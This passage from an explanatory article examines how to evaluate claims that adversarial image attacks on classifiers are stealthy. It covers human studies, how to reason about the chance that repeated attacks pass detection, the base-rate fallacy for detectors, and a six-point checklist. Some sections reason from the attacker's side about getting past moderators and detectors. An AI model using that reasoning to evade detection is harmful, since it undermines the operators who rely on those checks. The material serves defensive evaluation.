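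The study had only eight participants, so its percentages are less certain than they look. They are consistent with 400 judgements per type of picture, which would give a margin of error of about 5 points for DiffAttack if all judgements were independent. But some people are more suspicious than others, so judgements by the same person are related. If individual results typically differ from the average by 20 points, the margin with eight people is about 17 points. DiffAttack's lead of 38 points would probably still hold with that margin, but the difference of 7.5 points between the new attack and P2FA might not. Shaar and colleagues describe the study as a directional signal.

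The comparison of success rates is also uneven. The new attack has a stated L∞ budget of 16/255, but it only penalises larger changes rather than forbidding them. If every colour value moved by 16 steps, the PSNR would be 24.0 dB, the lowest possible within the budget. The new attack's pictures average 22.3 dB when designed on ResNet-50, so at least some exceed the budget. P2FA and GI-FGSM average 26.9 and 25.9 dB.

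Shaar and colleagues included a step that smooths the altered code as a compromise between attack success and similarity to the original. Removing it raised the average success rate from 89.9% to 98.2%, but also raised LPIPS, on which higher scores mean a greater difference from the original, from 0.23 to 0.38.

### Using an attack repeatedly

An attacker who posts many pictures may need all of them to pass inspection. If the inspector has a 10% chance of flagging each picture and the checks are independent, the probability that 20 pictures all pass is 0.9^20, or about 12%. For a 90% chance that all 20 pass, the detection rate would have to be about 0.5% per picture.

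Independence means that the result of one check doesn't affect the odds of the next. This assumption can fail in either direction:

- If the attacker sends the same file 20 times to a detector that always gives it the same score, either every copy passes or none does. The chance that all pass is still 90%.
- Suppose half of the moderators never notice the attack and the other half flag 20% of its pictures. The average is still 10%, but if one moderator handles all 20 pictures, the chance that they all pass is about 51%.
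- If moderators look more closely at an account after a suspicious upload, or a program compares uploads with one another, the chance can be well below 12%.

Testing complete series of inputs avoids the assumption.

An attacker's chance of success also depends on what happens after a flag. In the invented test of 1,000 inputs, each input has a 15% chance of fooling the model and passing, a 15% chance of passing without effect, and a 70% chance of being flagged. Suppose the detector inspects each input before the model acts on it, and the attacker needs only one success. If a flag merely removes the input, 20 independent attempts give the attacker a 96% chance. If the first flag closes the attacker's only account, the chance is at most 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.70), or about 18%, however many inputs the attacker has prepared.

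### When attacks are rare

A detector can catch most attacks and still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Suppose it has a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%, and one input in 10,000 is adversarial. Among a million inputs, the results would be:

| Inputs | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 100 | 90 |
| Clean | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 flags (0.9%) are correct. Catching every attack would raise that share to just under 1% (100 of 10,099). For half of the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one in 11,000 clean inputs.

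Ignoring how rare attacks are is called the base-rate fallacy. Stefan Axelsson warned of it in a 2000 paper on detecting network intrusions. Erbacher (2022) writes in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that it is still unclear how low a false alarm rate has to be. Test sets can hide the problem, because if half of the test inputs are adversarial, 99% of the same detector's flags are correct.

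At these rates, human reviewers would have to open about 112 flagged inputs to find one attack. At 30 seconds per input, reviewing all the flags from a million inputs would take 84 hours. After so many false alarms, reviewers may start to dismiss flags without looking carefully.

Reviewers can also overrule a correct flag because the picture looks normal to them. If they confirmed 70% of the flagged attacks and 5% of the false alarms, they would confirm 63 attacks and about 500 clean inputs. Of the confirmed flags, 11% would be correct, but the overall detection rate would fall from 90% to 63%. Showing reviewers the model's output could help, because they might notice that it doesn't match the picture.

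Concentrating on inputs that are more likely to be adversarial also helps. If one in 100 uploads from new accounts is an attack, about 48% of the detector's flags on those uploads will be correct. The operator would still need another way to catch attacks from established accounts.

### How to judge a stealth claim

The following six checks apply to claims about people as well as programs, except for the fifth, which concerns automatic detectors.

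1. Does the claim name the inspector? If it doesn't, the paper will often call an attack "imperceptible" on the strength of a norm, a quality score or a few sample pictures. A combined ranking of eight quality measures in the study by Fazlija and colleagues put NCF first, although people gave its pictures the worst ratings. Results also differ between inspectors. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, gave only 29% of AdvPP's pictures a negative rating, while the average human rating was negative.

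2. Do the test conditions match those in which the attack has to work? A warning sign is a paper that doesn't say what participants could compare the picture with or how long they looked, or that takes the success rate and the detection rate from different settings. Participants in Shaar and colleagues' study accepted most of DiffAttack's pictures, but those in Fazlija and colleagues' study gave them an average rating of −1.39. The second study's target was a network trained to resist small perturbations, which may have forced the attack to make larger changes. The participants and instructions also differed. Combining one study's success rate with the other's detection rate would be meaningless.

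3. Did the same test include clean inputs? If not, the paper may compare the result only with chance or with a more conspicuous attack. False alarm rates from an earlier test are no substitute, because an attack can change how people see clean pictures. In four of Fazlija and colleagues' experiments, real pictures had average ratings of 0.92 to 1.03. In the experiments with AdvPP and another fairly inconspicuous attack, the averages were only 0.59 and 0.72, and participants took longer to decide.

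4. Does the paper count all attempts? Look for a number of inputs that shrinks between the success test and the detection test, or a detection rate for "successful" inputs without the success rate beside it. AdvPP had the best human rating of the six attacks, but that rating covers only the 241 pictures that fooled the network, out of 2,966 attempts. Fazlija and colleagues report both figures, so readers can see that the attack usually failed.

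5. Did the attacker know the detector? A paper that leaves this out typically runs a ready-made detector on finished attacks and doesn't say whether either side adapted to the other. The evaluator should let the attacker adapt and then measure the joint success rate again, because changes that evade the detector may make the input less likely to fool the model.

6. Does the paper state the uncertainty? Missing numbers of participants or pictures are an obvious sign that it doesn't. *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Sample Generation for Improved Stealthiness and Controllability* (2023) does give them, and they reveal that its comparison of visibility used only ten source images and 87 responses. Another sign is a paper that treats "no significant difference" as proof of stealth, since a small study can easily miss a real difference. Fazlija and colleagues instead used an equivalence test, which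 supports a stealth claim only if the data rule out a difference larger than a stated limit. They set the limit at 0.2 rating points. None of the six attacks passed, and even AdvPP's pictures scored 1.1 points below real ones. With this test, having too few participants makes it harder to claim stealth, not easier.
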